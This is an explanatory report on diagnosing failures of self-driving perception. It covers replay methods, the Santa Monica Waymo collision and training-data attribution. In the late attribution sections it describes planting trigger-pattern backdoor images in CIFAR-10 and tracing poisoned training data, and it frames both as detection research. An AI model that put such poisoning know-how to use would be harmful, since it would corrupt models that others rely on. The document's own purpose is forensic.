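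Waymo's freeway recalls may become another test. In a recall that NHTSA acknowledged in June 2026, the company restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter closed construction zones at speed, and promised a software remedy. At the end of November, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The second recall could be the promised remedy or a response to its failure, depending on which software the robotaxis were running when they entered those lanes.

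## Replaying the incident with one thing changed

Investigators who have the recording of a crash and a working copy of the software can run the incident again with one thing changed. This method, called counterfactual replay, is the most direct way to test a suspected cause. In open-loop replay, the recorded scene stays the same whatever the system does. In closed-loop replay, the scene responds to the system's actions, so when the software brakes, the simulated car slows down and the next camera image shows the road from its new position.

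### Five levels of replay

Replays range from a rerun on a desktop computer to a restaged crash on a test track.

| Level | What investigators do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Run the same network on the recorded sensor data | Does the failure come from the network and its input, or from a passing fault such as a late message? |
| Edited input | Remove or alter something in the recorded scene | Which feature of the scene made the difference? |
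| Module swap | Replace one module's output with the correct answer | Which module's error mattered? |
| Closed-loop simulation | Let the software drive again in a simulated scene | Would the change have prevented the crash? |
| Physical restaging | Recreate the scene with a real car and a dummy | Does the result hold with real light and real sensors? |

Investigators should first rerun the stored network on the recording, because this takes little effort and rules out many possible causes. If the network again gives the pedestrian a score below the threshold, the cause lies in the image, the network or the settings. If it now detects the pedestrian, investigators should look for a conventional fault on the day, such as images that reached the network late. They can also try an older network or a lower threshold on the same recording. But a rerun cannot show whether the car would have stopped,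 because the car's motion in the recording stays the same whatever the software outputs.

Editing the input is easiest in a simulator, which can delete a parked van and leave everything else unchanged. In a real photograph, somebody has to fill in the pixels behind the van, and the fill may itself change the network's score. Investigators can check for this by making an edit of the same size in an irrelevant part of the image. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to remove each object from a scene in turn and measure how the car's driving changed. The driving software in that experiment works from a list of objects, not images, so the results show which objects affected the driving but not what a camera network would have recognised.

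Physically restaging an incident uses real sensors and real light. The insurance institute's night-time tests, which varied a dummy's clothing and the street lighting, used much the same method. But testers can't reproduce the same low sun on demand, and they can do only dozens of runs on a test track, compared with thousands in simulation. Restaging is therefore better for confirming a result from simulation than for searching for a cause.

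### Replacing one module's output with the truth

A simulator has the correct position of every object, so its data can replace the output of a module that made a mistake. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) used this in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* to find the causes of crashes and traffic violations in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They built ideal substitutes for perception, prediction, localisation (working out where the car is) and control, but could not build one for the planner because no known method always finds the best path in time.

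1. Replace every module except the planner. If the violation still happens, the planner is at fault.
2. Otherwise, put the original modules back and replace them one at a time, starting with perception. The first replacement that prevents the violation identifies the faulty module.
3. Search that module's messages for the last moment at which correct output would still have prevented the violation.

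The last step tells investigators the latest point at which a correct detection could have prevented the crash. If a car could still have stopped after detecting a pedestrian two seconds before impact, its detector's earlier errors did not make the crash unavoidable.

Wan and colleagues tested the tool on eight real bugs, seven in the planner and one in perception. It found the right module and the right message every time, in 17.2 minutes at most. It also found the right module for every fault they planted, though for one fault in the control module it picked a message slightly too early or too late.

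The paper uses the fatal Tempe crash to motivate the tool but does not run it on Uber's software. Either a steady, correct classification of the pedestrian or a correct prediction of her path would probably have prevented the crash. The tool tries correcting perception first and stops at the first correction that prevents the crash, so it would probably have identified perception as the cause. Its output would not have mentioned the rule that discarded her earlier positions.

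The tool also assumes that only one module is at fault. Wan and colleagues defend this by noting that Waymo's cars had driven up to 18,000 miles between interventions by a safety driver, so two independent faults in the same mile would be extremely rare. But faults in different modules are not always independent, because one condition can expose several of them. A low sun, for example, can weaken the detection and break up the track at the same moment.

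*Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, presented in February 2025) examines faults that developers had reported in Autoware. In its fullest configuration, Autoware detects objects along several branches. One neural network processes lidar data, another processes camera images, and a simpler program groups nearby laser points into clusters. Later modules merge the results. An object disappears when every branch fails to deliver it, so there can be several separate ways to bring it back.

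The method first compares each module's output with the truth to see whether an object is missing, falsely detected, misclassified or in the wrong place. It then uses the software's known connections to draw a causal graph of the suspect modules. Where branches merge, it replaces the output of the shortest branch with the truth and runs the scene again. If the merged output becomes correct, the method keeps that branch and drops the others. Otherwise, it drops that branch. Finally, it corrects half of the remaining chain at a time until it has isolated the modules that caused the failure. On real faults, this took about three interventions and less than five minutes.

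Changing one thing is sometimes not enough to identify the cause. In a recording from Apollo, the software missed two pedestrians who were visible in the camera image. Correcting the camera detector alone did not fix the error, because the fusion module did not use the detector's output. The software detected the pedestrians only when the researchers corrected both modules, so neither module would have counted as a cause under the ordinary but-for test.

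The method achieved an average F1 score of 95.39% on seven groups of real faults. F1 combines the share of the modules it named that were faulty with the share of the faulty modules that it named. In the same test, the tool from Wan and colleagues scored 67.16%, largely because it stops searching too soon. The 95.39% score treats finding any one complete set of faulty modules as fully correct, but Wang and colleagues also scored their method in two stricter ways.

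| Autoware configuration | Best-matching set | All sets combined | Average over the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 97.47% | 78.32% | 65.43% |
| Lidar, two branches | 90.05% | 66.70% | 45.03% |
| Lidar clustering only | 97.60% | 97.60% | 97.60% |

The scores are lower when the object can be restored in more than one way. The method reliably finds what Yaacov and colleagues call a necessary explanation, because correcting the modules it identifies makes the failure disappear. But it does not reliably list everything that went wrong, and the explanation it finds depends partly on which branch is shortest. This may not matter to an engineer who wants a quick repair, but it should matter to a court deciding which of two modules' makers is at fault.

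Swapping a module can also show that the perception system did not cause the failure. One simulated Autoware car stopped at the foot of a ramp, and correcting the object detections made no difference. The planner was using the raw laser points as well as the list of detected objects, and it treated the points on the slope as an obstacle.

### Changing the scene and the settings

Once investigators have identified the right module, they still have to find what to change in it, and Apollo has 1,114 settings. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) searched for both the object that triggered an accident and the setting that allowed it.

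The main example in ROCAS is LAV, a research driving system that stopped abruptly in a simulated roundabout. One of LAV's networks uses the camera image to estimate the probability that the car needs to brake. A red truck ahead looked enough like a red traffic light to raise the estimate to about 0.2, and anything above 0.1 triggered emergency braking. ROCAS analyses such a case in four steps.

1. Rebuild the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and everything around it.
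2. Change the scene as little as possible until the accident disappears. In this case, removing the truck was enough.
3. Compare the messages between modules in the two runs, and find the module whose output diverged first.
4. Restore the original scene, and change that module's settings as little as possible until the accident disappears. Raising the braking threshold to 0.5 let the car through, while raising its maximum speed did not.

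Both searches must leave events before the accident almost unchanged. Otherwise ROCAS could "prevent" any crash by keeping the car parked. Comparing the messages cut the number of settings to search by an average of 85.8%. A search through all the modules found nothing in 12 hours.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types. For ten types, it identified a setting that was responsible. In the eleventh, vehicles hit a stationary car from the side or behind. In the twelfth, the car had no workable route and drove into a kerb or a bush. In both of these types, the software lacked a needed feature, so there was no setting to correct.

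In the red truck case, the finding depends heavily on what the method can change. The low threshold and the network's confusion of a truck with a traffic light both contributed to the stop, but ROCAS can identify only the threshold because it never alters the network.

The proposed remedy may also have side effects. When LAV braked for a traffic light that did not apply to it, ROCAS raised the same threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and a car with that setting might drive through some real red lights. Feng and colleagues checked for new hazards on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and every new setting improved the success rate, but variations on accidents are a poor sample of ordinary junctions.

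These methods don't work well on a system without modules. For an end-to-end network, ROCAS can identify only the triggering object, and there is no intermediate output to replace with ground truth. That rules out most of this diagnosis for Tesla's single network, but not for Waymo's design.

### Working from the recording alone

Replay needs the old software, a simulator and a reconstructed scene, but some methods try to use only the recording. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) divided recordings of simulated Apollo accidents into 0.08-second frames and discarded those that seemed irrelevant, which in one case shortened 17 seconds to four. For each dangerous moment that remained, it compared Apollo's prediction with what happened later in the recording. For example, if Apollo predicted that a van would wait and the van drove on, the prediction was wrong. If the prediction was right,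 the tool checked the planned path, and then whether the car had followed it.

The tool found at least one "causal event" in 103 of 110 accidents. One event, "vehicle out of control", appeared in all 103, because every accident took place in rain or snow. Loss of control might really have caused some of the accidents, but nobody repeated the drives on a dry road to check. None of the tool's five types of causal event is a perception error. If the software never detected a pedestrian, its messages would probably contain no track of that pedestrian for the tool to compare.

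A much newer method uses AI agents to read the recording. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) applied it to driverless haulage trucks that Volvo operates at mines and other industrial sites. An investigation there often begins with several gigabytes of data and a short ticket from someone who saw a truck misbehave. Conventional programs first pick out the relevant signals, and a language model condenses them into a timeline. Up to five AI agents then develop hypotheses separately, using methods such as fault trees or tracing calls through the code. A hypothesis ranks higher if several agents reach it.

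If the ticket's author already has a theory, only one of the analysts sees it. In one case, a truck stopped at a forbidden drop at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeat runs it drove onto the edge. The software looked for drops only below a certain speed, and the truck had briefly exceeded that speed, which switched the search off. The ticket's author had blamed the speed control. A single AI agent that had read this theory followed it in all three of its hypotheses. The group of analysts found the real mechanism but ranked it third.

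In ten of 12 solved incidents, the group named the file that engineers had repaired, and the single agent did so in eight. The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the group and $0.94 for the single agent. Two Volvo engineers who knew the repairs then judged the group's explanations. One accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine cases, and the other did so in four. In three cases the group found the right file or module, but neither engineer accepted any of its explanations.

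That disagreement is a reason not to treat the right location as the right cause. The method also never reruns the truck with something changed, so it produces hypotheses that an investigator would still have to test. It could be very useful for deciding which replay to run first.

### How the researchers knew the true cause

To score a diagnostic tool, researchers need cases in which they already know the answer.

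| Test | Cases | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 144 simulated accidents | Earlier papers on testing driving software had confirmed the cases |
| Sun and colleagues | 110 simulated accidents; 1,206 more with planted faults | The researchers checked the first group by hand and planted the faults in the second |
| Wan and colleagues | 8 real bugs, plus planted faults | Developers' repairs, an earlier paper, and the researchers' own planting |
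| Wang and colleagues | 7 groups of real faults, 12 of planted ones | Developers' bug reports and repairs, and the researchers' own planting |
| Seegers and colleagues | 12 industrial incidents | Engineers' repairs |

Some of the faults that Sun and colleagues planted were very crude, such as making Apollo ignore every other road user by default. They acknowledge that their planted faults do not reflect real ones. Their tool identified 96.44% of the accidents caused by planted prediction faults and 85.73% of those caused by planted planning faults. It would probably do worse on a prediction network that is nearly always right but makes a mistake about one unusual cyclist.

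Relying on past repairs introduces a different bias, because it limits the cases to faults that someone repaired and explained clearly. Wan and colleagues started with 9,711 accepted changes to Apollo's code and could reconstruct only six bugs. Faults in ordinary code are easier to document this way than a network's failure to recognise something.

A repair can hide the network's part in a failure. In one of the Autoware cases, the car did not detect a truck ahead. The lidar network missed it, and the clustering branch lost it too, partly because a limit on truck size was too low. The developers' repair addressed the limit, which could restore detection of the truck without anyone finding out why the network missed it.

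The hardest case for all these tools is a missed detection in which every module works as its makers intended. Replacing the detector's output with the truth will always implicate a detector that missed the pedestrian, because it compares that detector with a perfect one. This shows that the miss mattered to the crash, but not that the detector was defective or why it gave this pedestrian a low score. A fairer comparison would use the output of another network that only just meets the required error rate. If that network also misses the pedestrian, investigators have more reason to question the requirement, or the decision to drive in those conditions.

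### Three ways a replay can mislead

Two runs with identical settings can turn out differently, partly because the modules work in parallel and their messages do not always arrive in the same order. Wan and colleagues found that Apollo's position and timing never matched exactly between runs, and they suspect this randomness explains their tool's one error. Feng and colleagues treated the small differences in the first few seconds of two runs as background noise and looked for a sudden jump above it. In a stricter 2025 method, Wang and colleagues kept the simulator and the driving software synchronized and checked that the failure reproduced before relying on an intervention.

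Investigators should repeat both the unchanged run and the changed one. Suppose the original crash recurs in 60% of unchanged runs. A single crash-free run after lowering the threshold is weak evidence that the change prevented the crash, because 40% of unchanged runs are also crash-free. If lowering the threshold had no effect, five crash-free runs in a row would happen only about 1% of the time.

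A network may also treat simulated images differently from real ones. Wang and colleagues have some evidence that their simulated failures were realistic. They drove a real car running Autoware around a small residential community, and it failed twice in ways that resembled the simulated bugs. It missed a pedestrian standing close to a parked car 13 metres ahead, and a traffic cone 10 metres ahead. In both cases, the system no longer missed the object once they corrected the modules their method had identified. These results are encouraging, but two cases are too few to show how often simulation and reality agree.

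Neural scene reconstruction narrows the gap between simulation and reality by building the simulated scene from the incident's own recording. A program adjusts a three-dimensional model until its rendered images match the recorded ones. Investigators can then remove a vehicle or move the camera and render the scene again. The light and surfaces come from the actual street, whereas a conventional simulator uses generic models of roads and cars. The result is least reliable where the recording has gaps, such as the area hidden behind a removed vehicle. The method is therefore better for testing whether the car should have braked earlier in its lane than whether it should have swerved, which would take the camera away from the recorded path.

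Before editing a reconstruction, investigators should run the network on the unedited version. Suppose the network gives a pedestrian a score of 0.34 in the recorded image and 0.40 in the reconstruction. If removing the glare then raises the score to 0.62, the glare probably mattered. If the score rises only to 0.44, the change is smaller than the error the reconstruction introduced.

The other people in the scene are harder to reconstruct, because they might have acted differently if the car had. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) rebuilt crashes in a simulator and replaced one vehicle with an automated car, while the other followed a predetermined path. If the automated car brakes early, a vehicle following it on a fixed path may hit it, even though a real driver would have slowed down. A fixed path can also hide a danger,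 such as a real driver swerving into the lane the automated car chose for its escape.

Simulating people's reactions would solve this problem, but the result would then depend on a model of human behaviour. Fixed paths are reasonable for the last second before a collision, when people have little time to respond, but much less reasonable for a replay that starts ten seconds earlier. For a longer replay, it is safer to try several plausible reactions and report how many lead to a crash.

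### The modelled driver in Santa Monica

Waymo offered a counterfactual of its own after one of its robotaxis hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign during the morning drop-off. The girl got out of the fifth car and ran across the road through the gap between it and a large SUV. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph with nobody inside. It braked but struck her with the front right of the car, and she had minor injuries.

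Waymo said its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the collision was much less severe than it would have been with that driver.

Waymo's published model of an attentive driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The model uses data on real drivers to estimate how quickly such a person would respond once the situation became surprising, and then applies the brakes. In one respect the comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because many real drivers are less attentive.

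But the comparison also starts the human driver at the robotaxi's speed and position when the girl appeared, so it tests only how the driver reacts from then on. A careful person might already have slowed down beside a queue of cars outside a school, knowing that a child could step out.

Suppose both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. By rough arithmetic, starting to brake about 0.3 seconds sooner would reduce the speed at which the car hits the girl from 14 mph to 6 mph. Now suppose the human driver takes one second to react and is just as far away when the girl appears, but approaches more slowly.

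| Human driver's speed on approach | Result |
|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits the girl at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits her at about 8 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops about 1.5 metres short |

The reaction time and braking force are assumptions, so the exact results are not estimates for this crash. But they show that driving 5 mph slower could have helped more than the robotaxi's faster reaction. Even if Waymo's figures are all correct, they don't establish that a careful driver would have hit her.

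The legal speed limit doesn't determine what a careful speed would have been. The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, so the robotaxi must have left the slower zone only a moment before. The NTSB has not yet said how fast it was going in the 15 mph zone.

The federal inquiries cover how the car approached the scene as well as how it reacted. On 28 January, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency is examining whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time, whether Waymo's cars keep to speed limits near schools, and how this car behaved after the impact.

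Any replay would need the positions of the surrounding cars, because they determine when the girl first became visible and so when either driver could have started to brake. The two agencies' first accounts differ on this. NHTSA wrote that she ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas NTSB, using video from the school and the robotaxi, later described a queue of cars at a stop sign. NTSB is still working on the probable cause, and neither inquiry appears to have closed by early December 2026.

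## Tracing a failure to training data

A replay can show that a detector's miss mattered to a crash without showing why the detector missed. The cause may lie in the training data, so an investigator can ask whether the detector would still have erred if its developers had trained it on different data. Data attribution methods estimate the answer.

### Retraining without the suspected examples

An investigator can test suspected training examples directly by removing them, retraining the network and running it on the recorded image. Suppose the investigator finds 300 training images in which someone labelled a person in front of a low sun as background. If the retrained network detects the pedestrian, those images pass the but-for test.

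The first obstacle is training time. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained a network in 17 seconds on one graphics processor, but it only had to sort tiny photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten classes such as cats and trucks. A car's detector takes far longer to train, and an investigator usually has several suspicions to test.

Retraining once per suspicion is also not enough, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the effect of data as a change in the whole distribution of results over many training runs. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For a typical test image, the variance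 between runs on the same subset was about 3.4 times the variance from changing the subset. Researchers commonly average five runs to reduce this variation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pedestrian's score averages 0.30 when the suspected images are in the training data and 0.45 when they are not, and that scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the investigator trains one network of each kind, chance alone will often produce a gap of 0.15. With ten of each, the standard error of the gap falls to about 0.045, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.15.

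The test also needs a control, because deleting examples leaves less data to learn from. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) included one in an experiment on small language models learning arithmetic. The model solved none of 200 test problems after all the worked examples were removed from a stretch of training, but solved 148 when the same amount of data was removed at random. The worked examples mattered, though partly because they had the same format as the test.

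### The influence formula

Statisticians worked out decades ago how to estimate the effect of removing one example without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method to modern machine learning. Removing a training example z changes the loss on a test case by approximately

(1/n) · ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ̂)

- n is the number of training examples.
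- θ̂ is the list of weights in the trained network.
- L(z, θ̂) is the loss on example z, and L(z_test, θ̂) is the loss on the case under investigation.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each weight increases.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how the slopes of the average training loss change as the weights change. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ means that the first gradient is laid on its side, so that the whole product comes out as a single number.

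A negative result means that removing z would lower the loss, so z was harmful. The Hessian accounts for the other training examples, which constrain some changes to the weights more than others.

As an example, a toy detector has a single weight, θ, and outputs θ as the score for every image of a person at dusk. Of the ten training images that show such a person, six are correctly labelled 1 and four are wrongly labelled 0. With the loss ½(θ − label)², training sets θ to the average label, 0.6. A new pedestrian should score 1, so the loss is ½(0.6 − 1)² = 0.08. H is 1, the gradient for the pedestrian is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and the gradient for a wrongly labelled image is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. The formula gives (1/10) × (−0.4) × 0.6 = −0.024.

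| Images removed | Predicted change in loss | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One with the wrong label | −0.024 | −0.0244 |
| One with the correct label | +0.016 | +0.0188 |
| All four with the wrong label | −0.096 | −0.080 |

The estimate is close for one image. For all four it is impossible, because it would take the loss, which started at 0.08, below zero. The formula describes the effect of a small change to the original data, and it becomes less accurate as changes add up.

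The derivation assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training reached the bottom, and neither is normally true of neural networks. A network with 10 million weights also has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, so software has to approximate its effect. Koh and Liang still got a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a network that read handwritten digits, but it had only 2,616 weights. Part of the error in larger networks comes from the approximation. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) that a more accurate approximation can improve attribution significantly.

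### Datamodels, TRAK and a common score

Ilyas, Park and colleagues instead trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and recorded how confidently each network classified every test image. For each test image they then fitted a datamodel, a formula that gives every training image a weight and predicts a network's confidence by adding up the weights of the images it was trained on. When they removed chosen groups of training images, the predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98. If a driving network took one day to train, training 300,000 of them one after another on the same equipment would take more than 800 years.

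*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) got similar accuracy 100 to 1,000 times faster. It replaces the network with a much simpler model built from the network's gradients, which it compresses by random projection. Statisticians already had a good formula for how removing a training example affects this simpler model. TRAK averages the results over a handful of trained networks.

The same paper introduced what became the standard measure of accuracy, the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

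1. Draw many random subsets of the training data.
2. Retrain on each subset and record the output for the test case.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the results.

A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than guessing. Randomness in training lowers the score even for a perfect method. Under Vary and colleagues' formula, a perfect prediction for their typical CIFAR-10 image would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the results of single retrainings, and 0.77 with averages of five. They estimate this noise and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

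### More accurate methods since 2025

The car in a crash was running one particular network, but a method that averages over training runs estimates what a newly trained network would do. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) hold the starting weights and the order of the examples fixed, and ask how that particular network would have turned out with some examples missing. MAGIC works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate exactly how the final output responds to a small change in the weight given to each example. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement over ten training runs and tried to reduce the computing resources needed. The scores below are all for the same type of image classifier on CIFAR-10.

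| Method | Training data removed | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Older methods, measured by Ilyas and Engstrom | 1% | 0.25 |
| MAGIC, measured by Ilyas and Engstrom | 1% | 0.96 |
| MAGIC, measured by Chen and colleagues | 1% | 0.91 |
| MAGIC, measured by Chen and colleagues | 5% | 0.78 |
| Cheaper approximation, with 100 calculations shared among 500 test images | 1% | 0.45 |

For each prediction it explains, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation as training the network once. That is a lot for a developer who wants to study thousands of errors, but an accident investigator may have only one to explain. The training procedure also has to be "smooth", meaning that small changes to the data have well-behaved effects, and developers may have to alter their procedure to achieve this. If an investigator alters it after an accident, the network they study will not be the one that was in the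 car.

Long training runs may be a more serious problem. When Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to a complete run of 30,518 steps, the numbers grew until 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth gave usable scores, but their LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the typical LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. These were language models, and a driving detector might behave better, but that isn't a safe assumption.

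The ranking of individual examples was also almost unrelated between runs that differed only in their random choices or training settings, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09, but the kinds of data that mattered most stayed the same. An investigator who names 20 specific images as the cause may therefore be naming images that would not rank highly in another training run. Those images could still be relevant to a court concerned with one network, but a regulator who wants to know whether the next version will fail needs to know which kinds of data mattered.

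A high LDS also does not guarantee that a method finds the training images that caused a failure. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, planted 500 faulty images in CIFAR-10, 50 for each class. Each faulty image had a small black-and-white pattern in the corner and a wrong label, and the network learned to misclassify any image with the pattern. They then used each method to select the 50 training images it rated most responsible for such an error.

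| Method | Share of the planted images found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.1% |
| TRAK | 0.9% |
| A refined influence function | 5.8% |
| Similarity of the network's internal features | 98.5% |
| Tailor and colleagues' best method | 100% |

Redundancy may be part of the reason. If 50 images all contribute to the same error, removing any one of them changes little, so each can get a low score. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which the network succeeds only if it is trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. With all four present, removing any one group makes no difference, but removing groups 1 and 2 together causes a failure. This is the same problem as Suzy and Billy's rocks, and scoring groups one at a time cannot solve it.

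The planted pattern was conspicuous and always meant the same thing, which helps explain why plain similarity succeeded. In ordinary data, resemblance is a poor guide to cause. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), a study of image generators, found that with large training sets, removing a training image that closely resembled the output did not necessarily change the output much.

### How few examples can flip a prediction

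Another way to measure dependence on training data is to look for the smallest set of examples whose removal changes the model's answer. Yaacov and colleagues call this set a necessary explanation. Ilyas, Park and colleagues used datamodels to search for such sets for 300 CIFAR-10 test images, then checked them by retraining.

- For about half of the images, removing 250 or fewer training images (0.5% of the total) was enough to make the network wrong.
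- For a fifth of them, fewer than 40 were enough.
- When the researchers gave training images wrong labels instead of removing them, 35 were enough for half of the test images.

Koh and Liang could flip 335 of 591 correct answers from a classifier of dogs and fish by changing a single training image too slightly for a person to notice. By changing ten images, they could flip all but one of those answers.

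Finding a small set is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. A search through 50,000 images will often turn up a few dozen whose removal would change the prediction, and other sets may do the same. A small set shows that the prediction was fragile. It supports a claim of cause when something is wrong with its examples apart from their effect on the prediction. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, suggest that someone could contest a prediction by showing that the examples behind it are mislabeled or irrelevant. If the 40 images are instead accurate pictures of ordinary trucks, including them was not a mistake.

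If an investigator has to remove many images, say 5,000, before the answer changes, the failure probably reflects a broad pattern in the data. It makes little sense to blame any particular image, though a whole category might be at fault.

Most of these experiments also make a correct network fail, whereas an accident investigator starts with a failure and wants to know what would have prevented it. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, start from an unsatisfactory prediction and report that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples can always reverse it. But they used simple two-class models, and a reversal obtained by giving correct examples false labels doesn't explain the original error. For some missed pedestrians, there may be no sensible set of examples to remove, because the training data never included the right ones.

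### Data that were never there

Attribution ranks the examples in the training data, but many explanations of perception failures cite examples missing from it, such as the elderly patients in the regulators' model report of a missed pneumonia. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) likewise lists gaps in training content as a possible factor in an incident.

An experiment by Koh and Liang shows how far attribution can help. They trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital. Three of the 24 children in the data had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, which left four children, three of whom had. The model then made errors about many other children. For one of these errors, the four remaining children had influence scores 30 to 40 times as high as those of the next most influential patients.

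That is a useful clue, and an investigator who followed it would soon notice how few children were in the data. But the four records were accurate, and deleting the other 20 caused the failure. If the researchers had deleted the records of all 24 children, the method would still have produced a ranking, but with an adult at the top.

A search of the training set may find no similar cases, but *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing errors by customer-service agents, warns that a lack of similar training examples does not by itself explain an error. Networks handle many things they have never seen. To test whether the absence mattered, an investigator has to add similar cases and retrain the network. For the missed pneumonia, the test could go like this.

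1. Count the elderly patients with chronic lung disease in the training data, and write down the suspected gap before training anything.
2. Collect 2,000 more X-rays of such patients, leaving out the patient whose pneumonia the software missed. A network that has trained on the very case in question may simply have memorised it.
3. Train ten networks on the original data, ten with the new X-rays added, and ten with 2,000 X-rays of younger patients added instead.
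4. Set every network's threshold to give the same rate of false alarms. Otherwise the new data might help only by raising everyone's score.
5. Run all 30 networks on the missed X-ray and on those of other elderly patients.

The results might look like these invented ones.

| Training data | Networks that flag the missed case | Pneumonias missed in other elderly patients |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 10 | 24% |
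| Original and 2,000 younger patients | 2 of 10 | 23% |
| Original and 2,000 elderly patients | 9 of 10 | 13% |

These results would give the manufacturer good evidence for a remedy. The new X-rays help because of which patients they show, and they help other patients as well. The evidence that the shortage caused the miss is weaker, because extra data can make up for a fault somewhere else, just as a painkiller can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of painkillers. In the pneumonia example, the miss followed a software update, and the new X-rays might only be compensating for something the update broke.

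Enough closely similar training examples would probably correct almost any miss, so "too little data of this kind" nearly always passes the but-for test. That explanation becomes informative when something distinguishes this gap in the data from the many others. The investigator could check whether the network also does badly on other groups that are equally rare in the training data. If it does well on most of them, rarity alone cannot explain the failure. The gap also stands out if the product's intended use required the missing data, as when a manufacturer sells software for use on elderly patients but leaves them out of the training data.

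### Wrong labels and bad training settings

Training can go wrong even when the examples are suitable. Labels can be incorrect, the loss function can reward the wrong thing, and the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, can be too high or too low.

Influence scores can help find false labels. Koh and Liang reversed 10% of the labels on 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam. They then ranked the emails by influence and simulated a person checking them from the top. This found the false labels sooner than checking at random or starting with the emails on which the model had the highest loss. But a false label found this way is only a possible cause of a failure until somebody corrects it, retrains the model, and sees the failure disappear.

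For the other faults, software engineers have built tools that examine a network's code or monitor its training for symptoms. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) compared four of these tools on real and artificial faulty models. DeepFD did best and DeepDiagnosis worst, but all four missed many of the known faults.

The researchers first counted a tool's diagnosis as correct only if it matched the known repair. They then searched for other repairs that worked as well, and when they accepted these too, every tool's accuracy rose, sometimes substantially. A follow-up, *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), reports that some of the alternative repairs outperformed the known one.

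One engineer might fix a badly trained network by lowering the learning rate and another by changing the loss function, and each could then report a different cause. Both causes would pass the but-for test, as the glare and the threshold did in the dusk case. An investigator who stops at the first repair that works will miss the other cause. A more accurate report would list every repair tried and how well each worked, and would identify which setting departed from the developers' plan or from normal practice.

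### Attribution in real investigations

No published investigation of a real perception failure appears to have used data attribution. The closest is a proposal in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which lists attribution among the techniques available to an investigator with full access to a model and gives a scenario in which a provider traces bad behaviour to poisoned training examples. The paper recommends treating the results as "forensic indicators" and not as automatic proof of cause. That seems right, given how poorly some methods did at finding planted images. Attribution can narrow millions of training examples to a few hundred candidates, which investigators can then test by retraining the model.

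Access to the training data is a large part of the problem. Every one of these tests needs that data, and MAGIC also needs the exact order in which the network processed the training examples. Normally only the manufacturer could have either.

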